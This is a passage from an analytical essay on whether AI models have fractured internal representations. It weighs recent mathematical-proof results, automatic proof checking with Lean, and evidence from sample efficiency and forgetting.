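The models may have compensated for fractured representations with a great deal of search, but search alone can't fully explain the two proofs. If a model had one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof on each attempt, 50,000 independent attempts would give it a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. We would need to know how many attempts failed to judge how far this applies here. But a proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10^100 possible routes, far too many to try, so the model must also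 be good at recognising which steps are worth taking. That requires applying general principles to a case that no one has solved before, which fracture was supposed to prevent.

A better reply is that mathematics has checkable answers. A program such as Lean rejects any proof with a mistake, so even an unreliable model can produce reliable results if it tries often enough. Automatic checking also lets a model train on an almost unlimited supply of new problems. The frontier of mathematics may therefore not be short of data in the way Kumar and colleagues had in mind. The prediction could still hold for their other examples of frontiers, such as scientific hypotheses and new kinds of art, where checking is slow or there is no agreed test.

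But this reply narrows the hypothesis considerably. Kumar and colleagues did not say beforehand that subjects with checkable answers were exempt, and Stanley chose mathematics as his example. If every new success is an exception, the hypothesis can no longer be used to predict what models can do.

The remaining argument from performance is about how models learn. Sheppard and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it is still hard to get networks to learn from as few examples as people do and to keep learning without forgetting. Stanley suggests on The Jim Rutt Show that the enormous cost of training large models may be a symptom of fracture, because each new piece of knowledge is harder to add to a disorganised network.

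Fracture would explain these weaknesses, but so would other things. People might need fewer examples because evolution has already shaped their brains, and because they can choose what to look at and try things out. A unified network might also forget, since more of its tasks may rely on the same weights. To support the hypothesis, someone would have to reduce fracture in a large model and show that it then needed fewer examples or forgot less. The closest result so far is that the autoencoder penalty helped a small transformer learn modular division in fewer steps.
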